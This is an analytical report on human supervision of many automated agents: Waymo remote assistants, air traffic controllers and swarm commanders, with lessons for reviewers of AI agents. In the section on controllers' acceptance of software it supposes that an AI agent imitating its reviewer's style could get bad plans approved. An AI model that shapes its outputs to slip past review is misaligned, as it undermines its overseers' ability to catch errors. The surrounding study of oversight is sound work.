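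The limit for the first ten minutes is the more useful idea because it addresses the worst period instead of the average. A company with many AI agents could rehearse its own worst period by switching off a shared service and counting the requests that reach the reviewer.

The comparison with the refinery has limits. A refinery keeps running while its alarms sound, so the operators had to find the cause before conditions got worse. Each Waymo assistant had a simpler question to answer, and the cars stayed where they were until someone answered it.

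### What companies told Senator Markey

Outsiders can't work out how close Waymo's assistants normally are to their limit. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance in February 2026, and all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo treats this number as a trade secret and argues that the raw count is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. That may be true, but without the count it is impossible to judge whether 70 people are too few to cope with a surge.

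Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and don't need a US driving licence. Signals between them and the cars take about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The office worries that such delays could make advice out of date. In a blackout, though, the wait for an assistant matters far more, because a four-minute wait is about a thousand times as long as a 250-millisecond delay.

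Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information, though every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice. So the software doesn't catch every wrong approval, and assistants hurrying to clear a long line of requests might make more of them. Waymo scores its assistants on both accuracy and speed.

### New rules and later incidents

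California's rules now address some of what went wrong. Under regulations described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also restrict the size of a company's fleet. But the 30-second limit doesn't apply to requests from cars, so a company could meet it while hundreds of cars waited for help.

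Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, including whether several stopped at once. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a stop counts only if it happens in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive the car. More than 96% of the stops in the blackout would not have qualified, because the cars eventually drove on. The Public Utilities Commission's measure, which produced the figure of 1,593, shows more clearly when remote assistance is overloaded.

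California has since enacted another law, SB 1246. An earlier version would have required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger robotaxis, according to a California Legislature analysis. Across Waymo's fleet of 3,000, that would have meant 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The summary in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, doesn't mention a ratio, but it says companies would have to tell cities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), companies can be fined up to $10,000 if their cars block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and the requirements for remote drivers and local support staff take effect in 2028.

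A fixed ratio would have been a crude safeguard, because the number of assistants a company needs depends on how many requests one event can set off. Waymo can reduce the number of requests by changing its software.

Waymo's cars have blocked San Francisco's streets again since the blackout. On 4 July 2026, dozens stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show, and several ran out of battery (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The cars that ran out of battery needed recharging, so faster answers from remote assistants would not have moved them.

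On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. This time Waymo had reduced its fleet beforehand because of the forecast, and it paused the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can be stranded and how many can request help at once, whether or not the assistants can help.

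## Air traffic controllers and aircraft that can conflict

Waymo's assistants can normally answer a car's question without knowing where the rest of the fleet is, but an air traffic controller can't answer a pilot without knowing where other aircraft are. A pilot who wants to climb needs a clearance, which is the controller's permission or instruction to fly at a particular height, in a particular direction or along a particular route. Whether the climb is safe depends on every other aircraft that will be nearby. Controllers therefore judge joint plans all day, which makes their job the closest established match to approving the combined plans of many AI agents.

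Air traffic controllers' main safety rule is that aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, according to the British training course that Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Trainees also learn to "ensure" separation, which means that the aircraft should stay apart even if the controller never gives another instruction.

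When one aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that is crossing its path, a controller who expects it to get through in time could clear the whole climb at once. The safer method is to clear it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and to allow the rest of the climb once the two have passed. If the radio fails in between, the two aircraft stay separated by height. A reviewer of agents' plans could likewise ask whether the combination would still be safe if she approved one step and then got called away.

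### Sectors and their limits

Air traffic centres divide the sky into sectors and make one controller, often with an assistant, responsible for each. When traffic is light, a centre merges neighbouring sectors so fewer people can cover them. London's area control centre typically has 5 to 15 merged sectors open at a time, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). Before an aircraft crosses a boundary, staff in the two sectors agree where and at what height it will cross, so the next controller can plan for it without following everything the first one does.

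American sectors also have a traffic limit called the Monitor Alert Parameter. When forecast traffic exceeds it, traffic managers get a warning and can delay or reroute flights before they arrive. In a NASA simulation of five sectors near Cleveland, the limit for present-day traffic was 18 aircraft, as Mercer, Homola and colleagues report in *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*. Eighteen aircraft form 153 pairs and 36 form 630, so doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict.

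Most of those pairs never come near each other, so the number of aircraft is only a rough guide to how hard a sector is to control. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) compared four sectors in another NASA simulation. The table shows two of them. The first was large, and the second was a small one where aircraft climbing from or descending to nearby airports crossed the paths of others in level flight.

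| | Large sector | Small sector with many climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of aircraft in heavy traffic | 34.7 | 28.0 |
| Average number of instructions sent to resolve conflicts | 86 | 112 |
| Average workload (1 to 6) | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Serious losses of separation | 0 | 7 |

The small sector had fewer aircraft but accounted for 55% of all the urgent, last-minute instructions in the four sectors. One controller said the traffic level mattered less than the "number of conflictions at any one moment".

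Predicted conflicts in the study also grew faster than traffic. Between the lighter and heavier traffic levels, the average number of aircraft rose by 35%, while predicted conflicts rose by 64%, or by 75% when the controllers also had to keep flights to an arrival schedule. Conflicts grew almost as fast as the number of pairs of aircraft within the sectors, which rose by about 80%.

If agents behave similarly, giving each reviewer a third more agents could increase clashes by much more than a third. A limit on agents per reviewer should also account for how much the agents share.

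### Testing a route before approving it

With trial planning, controllers don't have to imagine every crossing path. The controller draws a provisional route or picks a new height, and the software checks it against the predicted paths of the other aircraft and shows any conflict before the controller sends anything. In the simulation by Mercer and colleagues, the menu for choosing a height ran this check automatically. It showed which heights were clear and, for the others, how many minutes remained before two aircraft would get too close.

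The test works only if it includes what the controller has already approved. Suppose two aircraft are on crossing paths, one at 33,000 feet and the other at 37,000, and both crews ask for 35,000. If the software compares each request with the current traffic, both pass, because each aircraft would stay 2,000 feet from the other's current height. If the controller then approves both, the aircraft will meet at the same height. The software can detect the conflict if it updates its predictions after she approves the first request and before it tests the second. Uber's merge queue similarly tests a change on top of the ones before it.

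A controller can therefore safely approve a joint plan one request at a time, as long as each request is checked against the whole plan so far. She might still prefer to see both requests together, because otherwise the first crew to ask gets the height even if the second needs it more.

Trial planning also depends on good predictions. The NASA software normally predicted conflicts ten minutes ahead, but only five for aircraft that had left their planned route. It also added a safety margin, treating level aircraft as a conflict if they would pass within 5.9 nautical miles of each other instead of 5. For climbing or descending aircraft, whose paths are harder to predict, it used a vertical threshold of 1,500 feet instead of 1,000.

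### Two or three times the normal traffic

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used simulations to study whether software could find and solve conflicts as traffic grew. In August 2007, four retired controllers and five students handled one, two and three times the normal traffic, using anything from manual trial planning to full automation (Homola, 2008). Automation made the traffic safer and the work lighter, particularly at the higher traffic levels. In 2008, at two and three times normal traffic, the software solved 98% of the conflicts it found early, but a quarter of the urgent conflicts went unresolved.

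In the 2010 study by Homola and colleagues, six current, radar-qualified managers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and four retired controllers handled traffic at about 1.5 times and twice normal levels. The software found the conflicts and sent routine solutions straight to the aircraft. It flagged any solution that needed a turn of more than 31 degrees or an altitude change of more than 2,200 feet, and the controller dealt with those. The controller also put aircraft back on course after the software had turned them to avoid an imminent conflict.

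Workload stayed low, averaging about 1.8 on the six-point scale at the lower traffic level and between 2.0 and 2.3 at the higher one. But losses of separation rose from 2 to 18, so the workload ratings reflected little of the change. The controllers' safety ratings were more informative. They rated the operation as safe 91% of the time at the lower level and 68% at the higher one.

The work passed to people also grew faster than the traffic. Without arrival schedules, controllers supplied 14% of the early solutions at the lower traffic level and 21% at the higher one, where there were also more conflicts to solve. This implies that the number of solutions controllers supplied roughly doubled while traffic rose by about a third. A company that assumes a fixed share of requests will be escalated could likewise underestimate how much time its reviewers need as requests increase.

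Mercer and colleagues ran the most informative comparison in 2012, testing four divisions of labour in six 40-minute runs each. Seven FAA managers, one of them recently retired, served as five radar controllers and two supervisors. Eight retired controllers filled supporting roles.

| Condition | Traffic limit per sector | Who solved conflicts | Average workload (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | The controller, by voice | Nearly 3 |
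| Minimum | 22 | The controller, with trial planning | Nearly 3 |
| Moderate | 27 | The controller, who could ask the software for solutions | Nearly 3 |
| Maximum | 36 | The software, which flagged the cases it couldn't solve within set limits | Just under 2 |

The software detected 2,323 conflicts, of which 25 became losses of separation. Fifteen of those 25 happened in the Moderate condition. The Maximum condition had twice the Baseline's traffic but no more losses of separation.

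The Moderate condition most resembles supervising AI agents, because the controllers could ask the software for a solution, edit it and send it. The experiment can't show that a person who approves software's proposals is more dangerous than software that acts alone. In the Moderate condition, only half the aircraft could receive digital instructions, so the controllers had to handle two kinds of traffic. They also went through the four conditions in the same order, so they had more practice by the last one.

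Mercer and colleagues suspect that some of the controllers' own solutions created new conflicts. The Moderate condition had about as many conflicts as the Maximum, despite having a quarter fewer aircraft. They call for further analysis, but the explanation is plausible because a busy controller who resolves a conflict between two aircraft can easily push one of them towards a third.

The study supports changing the whole job instead of adding tools to the old one. In the Minimum and Moderate conditions, controllers got better tools but remained responsible for every conflict as traffic grew. The software took over routine conflicts only in the Maximum condition. The researchers also changed the rules on blame so that controllers weren't accountable for conflicts the software had never detected or flagged.

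### Whether controllers accept the software's solutions

Controllers often have a preferred way of solving a conflict, such as turning one aircraft behind another instead of changing its altitude. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested whether this preference affects how controllers judge proposed solutions. Sixteen professional controllers accepted more of the proposals that matched their own style, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

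Some controllers even rejected their own earlier solutions when they believed they came from software. Westin and colleagues followed up with 14 controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, which examined three possible reasons: people don't solve the same problem the same way twice, they distrust software as a source, and the display affects their judgement. A later study by Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli, in which 34 controllers worked with an AI agent, again found that how well a solution matched a controller's style affected whether they accepted it.

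This is useful for getting people to use a tool, and a familiar plan may be easier to check. But a familiar plan isn't necessarily safe. An AI agent that learned to write plans in its reviewer's style would probably have a higher acceptance rate, including for bad plans, so the reviewer's catch rate could fall.

Conflicts that the software misses are a separate problem. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and their work was less demanding. When it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. Anthropic's testers likewise did worst on the commands that the classifier had missed. A display of clashes between agents' plans could have the same effect if reviewers stop looking for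 clashes it doesn't show.

### Two aircraft over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both were following valid clearances, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety site. They were the only aircraft in that upper sector, according to RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, so no limit on traffic would have flagged the danger.

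*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes how one controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and was occupied with a late flight approaching another airport. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. At about the same time, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other, issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

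The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the Boeing's crew obeyed their on-board system. Swissinfo reported that the Boeing's crew did not tell the controller they were descending until 13 seconds before the collision. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

| Who gives the instructions | Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller alone | Descends | Stays level | They probably miss |
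| The on-board systems alone | Climbs | Descends | They probably miss |
| Half from each | Descends | Descends | They collide |

Each plan was reasonable, and the crews carried out half of each. The controller couldn't have spotted this by checking his own instruction more carefully, because he didn't know what instructions the crews had received from their on-board systems.

According to FlightGlobal, the investigators concluded that the on-board system is a last line of defence and that pilots must follow its instructions, even against the controller's orders. International rules were ambiguous about this at the time. The investigators also criticised the controller's employer, Skyguide, for its training and safety management, and Skyguide accepted the criticism.

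Something similar could happen wherever a person and an automatic safeguard can both redirect AI agents. Suppose two agents are about to overload a server. The safeguard moves the first agent to a backup server just as the reviewer moves the second one there. Either move alone would have solved the problem, but together they overload the backup. The reviewer needs to see what the safeguard has just done, and everyone needs to know in advance whether the reviewer or the safeguard has priority.

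NASA's later simulations had a milder version of this problem. One participant in the 2010 study said "controller and automation fought against each other at times". In the Maximum condition of the 2012 simulation, controllers could block the software's urgent instructions for a conflict they wanted to handle themselves, so that the controller and the software wouldn't both try to resolve it.

### AI that controls simulated aircraft

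No system in operation makes controllers' decisions for them, according to Carvell and colleagues. The tools in use predict paths and point out possible conflicts, but don't suggest what to do. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents that could.

Carvell and colleagues gave two of these agents, Hawk and Falcon, the practical exams that NATS sets its trainees. Hawk follows rules that the researchers wrote after interviewing experts, while Falcon searches for the safest and most efficient set of routes. Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises. An instructor watched and wrote a report, and a separate assessor decided the grades. The researchers improved Hawk after the first exam and tested it again.

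| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon failed on safety although its aircraft never got too close to each other. The assessor objected that it hadn't ensured this, so a slow pilot or a change in the wind could have led to a conflict. Hawk's aircraft also stayed separated throughout, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Scored only on outcomes, both agents would have received full marks. Someone who judges AI agents by whether their past plans caused harm could miss unsafe plans in the same way, especially after only a few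 runs.

Hawk's first exam also shows that one aircraft can cause problems for several people. Three aircraft didn't reach the heights that Hawk's sector had agreed with its neighbours, and one missed by so much that it involved two other sectors above.

Instructors also found Hawk's methods more recognisable than those of Falcon, which tended to choose highly optimised routes over orderly, repeatable ones. Given the work of Westin and colleagues, controllers might accept Hawk's proposals more readily. The exams didn't test this, because the agents issued clearances without needing anyone's approval. The partners' next step was a 2026 experiment in which an AI agent would receive live data on real aircraft, according to Aerospace America.

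In the United States, AI is now used in traffic planning, which happens hours or days before controllers direct the flights. The FAA began using a tool called SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. It combines about 200 data streams to predict congestion, and staff must review its recommendations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

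A SMART recommendation passes through several people. Specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to the centres that manage the affected airspace. Local managers there make the decision. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), the tool had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes each. That is fewer than four flights a day, so it is weak evidence of how well the reviewers would cope with a large number of proposals. The FAA is now extending the tool to all 22 of its en route centres, although more than two dozen members of Congress had asked it to pause the Washington rollout and explain how it had tested the tool and trained staff.

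### How much of this works for AI agents

Aircraft are unusually easy to check for conflicts. The same separation rule applies to every pair, the software can measure separation in miles and feet, and the controller's system already has each aircraft's position and planned route. The rule also concerns only two aircraft at a time, so if every pair stays far enough apart, the whole sector satisfies it. Checking pairs isn't enough for a shared budget, because any two agents' plans can fit within it while all the plans together exceed it.

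Most office and software tasks have no measurable separation standard like aviation's 5 nautical miles. One agent may email a sponsor promising top billing on the street party's poster while another agent offers it to a different sponsor. A computer could not detect this conflict without understanding the emails, which may not share a file or a recipient. A language model could look for such contradictions, but it would miss some, and the reviewer might still trust it, as controllers trusted an imperfect conflict aid.

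Trial planning should carry over best to the parts of a joint plan that have a measurable limit, such as the budget or the hall's calendar. Limits like those on the NASA software's own solutions could also apply to agents. An agent might reschedule a delivery by an hour without asking, but need approval to move it by a day.

Sectors are also a promising idea for agents. One person could approve everything that affects the guest list and another everything that affects the budget, with an agreement about what each can expect from the other. This is harder than dividing airspace, because an aircraft is in one sector at a time, while a catering order involves both the guest list and the budget.

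Unlike most agents, aircraft in flight can't stop and wait for an answer. But controllers get far more preparation than most people who supervise agents. NATS trainees spend five months on the basic course, including about 30 simulator exercises, before more advanced training.

Even these experts don't fully agree on what good control is. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 exercises, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Reviewers of AI agents would probably agree less, because they have no common curriculum or separation rule.

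## One commander and a swarm of 100 robots

An air traffic controller clears each aircraft separately, so every extra aircraft adds work. A swarm commander can send out dozens of robots with one instruction, but somebody has to work out beforehand where each robot goes and how they will avoid each other. The commander then approves a joint plan that other people, or their software, designed.

### How many robots one person can serve

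Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person takes to see what the robot needs and get it working again. The usual estimate is

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a search robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help. The fan-out is (60 + 10) / 10 = 7. The person helps each robot in turn, and as she finishes with the seventh, the first needs her again. Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds would raise the fan-out to 13, and so would halving the interaction time to 5 seconds.

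Early experiments found a limit of about this size. In 2009, Wang, Lewis and colleagues had people search a simulated disaster site with 4, 8 or 12 robots. People did better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12.

The formula overestimates how many robots one person can handle because it assumes that robots need help in a regular rotation. In practice, two or three may get stuck at once while the person is busy with another. The next table uses a standard queueing model that keeps the averages of 60 and 10 seconds but lets individual times vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

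| Robots | Working alone (average) | Waiting for help (average) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 5 seconds |
| 7 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 35 seconds |
| 15 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 80 seconds |

With seven robots, the simple formula predicts that six will be working alone at any moment, but the average here is 4.9. Adding more robots barely helps. The person can restart at most one robot every 10 seconds, and each then works for 60 seconds, so on average no more than six can be working while the rest wait.

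Waiting explains why performance levels off, but not why it got worse with 12 robots. People probably also lost track of what each robot was doing.

The formula also assumes that robots don't affect each other. Robots in a narrow corridor block each other, so each one needs help sooner, and the person has to check where the others are going before she moves any of them. If crowding cut the neglect time to 40 seconds and raised the interaction time to 20, the fan-out would fall from 7 to 3. Times measured with a single robot therefore overestimate how many robots a person can manage in a crowded space.

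According to *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), the number of robots one person can command varies too much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour for there to be a universal limit.

### Choosing a play

A play is a tactic prepared in advance, like a set piece in football. The commander chooses the play and its target, and software assigns the robots.

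*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a system in which one commander supervises the swarm through a virtual reality headset that shows a miniature model of a town. She can point at a building and choose "Surveil". Software called the dispatcher then picks nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle plans its own route. When a drone's battery runs low, another can take its place without an instruction from her.

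Before a deployment, the team also wrote a plan for the whole mission, divided it into phases, and tested it in a simulator. For the first phase, the team usually assigned groups of drones to separate regions of the town to reduce the risk of collisions on the way out and back. During the mission, the commander started the plan for each region or phase by pressing a virtual button.

Plays change the fan-out calculation because the commander now instructs groups instead of single robots. Suppose a group of ten robots can search a building on its own for five minutes, and she needs 30 seconds to send it to the next one. The fan-out is (300 + 30) / 30 = 11 groups, or 110 robots. If she had to instruct each robot separately, with the same times, she could manage only 11 robots. The gain depends on the software handling everything that happens among the ten robots in a group without her help.

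### The mock town at Fort Campbell

Adams and colleagues studied this system in November 2021, at the final field exercise of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. The robots searched a mock town at an army base for an important target. Printed markers that the robots could read with their cameras stood for clues, civilians, enemies and explosives. Some markers could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a simulated medic revived it.

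The swarm combined small wheeled robots with several models of drone, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. Two people took turns as commander, and most shifts lasted between one and three and a half hours. They couldn't see the town directly. Both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017.

In the shifts with workload measurements, a single commander passed 100 robots only if simulated vehicles are counted. These looked almost the same as real ones in the headset. On 16 November, the team prepared 10 ground robots and 81 drones, and the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily all at once. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles working together.

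The difference matters because simulated vehicles couldn't block each other. When many physical robots set off together, they got in each other's way, and the commander sometimes had to free them.

The commander also had plenty of help from other team members, who changed batteries, watched for danger and ran the dispatcher. One of them often told the commander which building to search next.

### How often the commander was overloaded

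During twelve shifts, sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, neural networks used these readings to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 as the threshold for overload. An experimenter also asked the commander for ratings about every ten minutes.

Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1%) reached the threshold, which is about 31 minutes in 17 hours. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range.) Eight of the twelve shifts included some overload, and no estimate was low enough to suggest that the commander had too little to do.

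The overload came in bursts. The table shows three of the longest that the paper describes.

| When | How long | What the commander was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November, 12:44 | 4 minutes 15 seconds | Creating tactics by hand and trying to issue them while the system kept failing |
| 16 November, 10:43 | 3 minutes 35 seconds | Working out which vehicles were active, neutralised or short of battery |
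| 16 November, 10:23 | 2 minutes 10 seconds | Sending out more vehicles, some of which blocked each other |

Important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift on 16 November. In that period, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The commander would normally have waited for blocked vehicles to free themselves, but stepped in early to keep the swarm moving for the visitors.

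In most of these cases, the commander had stopped using plays and gone back to managing vehicles individually. One commander described feeling "red lined" when the automatic assignment of vehicles wasn't trustworthy and the vehicles for every tactic had to be picked by hand. A commander working this way has a fan-out closer to 7 than to 110 but still has 100 vehicles in the field.

The commander can also lose the information needed to judge a joint plan. During one network problem, which one commander described as "flying blind," the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept sending new instructions.

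The workload estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the figure for visual effort came from an older model of one person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap because the commander's job consists largely of looking at moving vehicles. The noise meter also failed at some point in every shift. Stress raises heart rate, so nerves may explain some of the overload on 16 November. The commanders' own ratings were mostly lower than the estimates.

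### What the exercise measured

The exercise shows that a highly trained commander can run missions with a large mixed swarm in difficult conditions, usually without being overloaded. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions. The robots faced wind, power lines and failing radio links, so this is better evidence than a laboratory simulation can give.

The study doesn't establish that the commanders could recognise a bad joint plan. Nobody gave them a flawed plan to see whether they would refuse it, so the study didn't measure how often they would catch one. As in NASA's air traffic simulations, a manageable workload is weak evidence that the person is catching problems, because a commander who hardly reviews the plan could also be comfortable.

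In one shift, the team tested having both commanders work at once. The team prepared 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles, and the commanders deployed 110 of them. One commander took the west side of their area and the other took the east. They could talk, but neither could see a tactic the other was preparing until it was sent.

The commander on the west side had no overload in that shift and said the workload was lower than usual. The commander on the east side, whom the sensors didn't cover, felt it was higher. That commander had to warn the other about possible conflicts and work out whose instructions had caused events near the boundary. In the last few minutes, both were sending vehicles to the east side and had to coordinate aloud. Dividing the area seems to have worked until both had to work in the same part of it. Two people who divide a team of AI agents between them would probably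 run into the same problem.

### When the size of the swarm changes

A commander's swarm shrinks as batteries run out and grows when new vehicles launch. Hunt and colleagues tested how these changes affect the person watching the swarm.

Thirty-four people, recruited online, took part in two studies. Each participant watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a screen. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and at the end the participant named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16.

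After a small increase in the number of drones, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as the previous workload carrying over. When the number changed by eight or more, the carry-over disappeared from the ratings, but people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

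A simpler explanation for the ratings is that people who barely noticed a change from 12 drones to 10 gave nearly the same rating as before. They would have noticed a drop from 24 to 8 and reconsidered. Whichever explanation is right, small changes had modest effects and barely affected accuracy.

The fall in accuracy after a large increase is the more useful result for people supervising agents. A coding agent can start several subagents within seconds, so its user may go from watching three agents to watching 12. Adding them a few at a time would be an easy precaution. But the participants only had to watch, and software can easily detect that a drone has vanished. Hunt and colleagues point out that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

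### Fifteen drones over a model city

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, gave experienced pilots a job closer to that. FleetScape is a mixed reality interface that shows the pilot a three-dimensional model of a city within the real room. The model shows each drone, its route and the parts of each building it has inspected. A flat map, a status board and a panel for the selected drone appear beside the model. The pilot can fly one drone by hand or change its route while the others continue on their own.

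Six pilots, five of them licensed, each supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. They had seven minutes to inspect as many as possible of 532 points on five buildings. Some drones lost their GPS signal. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
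| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

(The last row is the number of drones multiplied by the average for each.)

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while staying aware of the situation. But their data suggest that the safe limit is lower, because pilots' awareness of the drones' status fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones and barely changed beyond 10. Neither conclusion is firm, because the study had six pilots and their scores varied widely.

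The fall in output per drone is weaker evidence about the pilots' performance than it seems. Fifteen drones sharing 532 points could inspect at most 35.5 each, so they could not have matched the ten-drone fleet's 38.2 per drone, however well the pilots supervised them.

A company looking only at output would choose 15 drones, since that fleet covered about 90% of the points. But the pilots gave up much of their control to reach that coverage. With five drones, they rerouted individual ones to finish faster, while with 15, several left the drones to the autopilot and responded mainly to alerts. One licensed pilot said five would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be pushing it, and 15 was only for a simulator.

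These numbers are far smaller than OFFSET's, but the pilots had to rescue drones one by one, while the OFFSET commanders could usually send out a group and ignore a robot that dropped out. Losing a cheap robot in an empty mock town also matters much less than losing a drone over a busy street. Two of the FleetScape pilots asked for something like a play, which would let them control drones in groups, such as all those working on the same building.

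### One pilot and one drone, unless the FAA agrees

In the US, nobody may pilot more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, under the regulation reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. Companies that deliver packages beyond the pilot's sight also need an air carrier certificate and a further exemption or waiver, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*.

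The FAA grants exceptions case by case. Its *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* for Wing, a drone delivery company, lets one pilot operate several small drones. In March 2024, the FAA allowed a single pilot to fly up to three of Hylio's large farm drones.

Proposed FAA rules called Part 108 would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. They would let a company with a delivery permit have up to 100 drones active at once, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). A company that wants more would need a certificate, which brings closer oversight. The limit applies to the company's active drones, not to the number each person supervises. On that number, the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says only that the agency will evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case. Flight coordinators, who wouldn't need a pilot's certificate,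 would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary.

The final rule had been under government review since July and was still there on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). So the US still has no general figure for how many delivery drones one person may supervise. The number depends on what the FAA has allowed each company.

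Deciding case by case makes sense, because fan-out depends on how long the drones can manage alone and how quickly a person can help them. But a company shouldn't measure those times only on calm days, because a sudden storm could leave every drone in a city needing help at once, much as the blackout did with Waymo's cars.

### What the designer of a play decides

With plays, the commander makes fewer decisions and each one covers more. The mission plan on 16 November contained eight tactics, which together were meant to send out all 91 physical vehicles. Someone approving vehicles one at a time would have had to make 91 decisions and consider 4,095 pairs of vehicles. Eight tactics form 28 pairs, and their designers can test the tactics together in a simulator before the mission starts.

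The tests cover only what the designers prepared. As the robots found clues, the commanders issued their own tactics on top of the mission plan, and nobody had rehearsed those combinations. One commander said there was no real way to change a mission plan itself in response to new information, and that one wrong signal at the start could have serious consequences.

A flaw in a play also recurs every time someone uses it. The dispatcher treated physical and simulated drones as interchangeable, which was convenient for the developers. But on an early shift with both kinds, a tactic meant for simulated drones could have made real ones take off beside people working in the launch area, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand.

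AI agents could use plays for recurring jobs. A street-party play might close the guest list before ordering the meals, and stop all spending at 100 pounds. The organiser would approve the play once, supplying a date and a guest list, instead of comparing new plans written by every agent. But if the play's designer had assumed an indoor party, the play might never check the weather forecast, and the organiser would receive no request to remind her about it.

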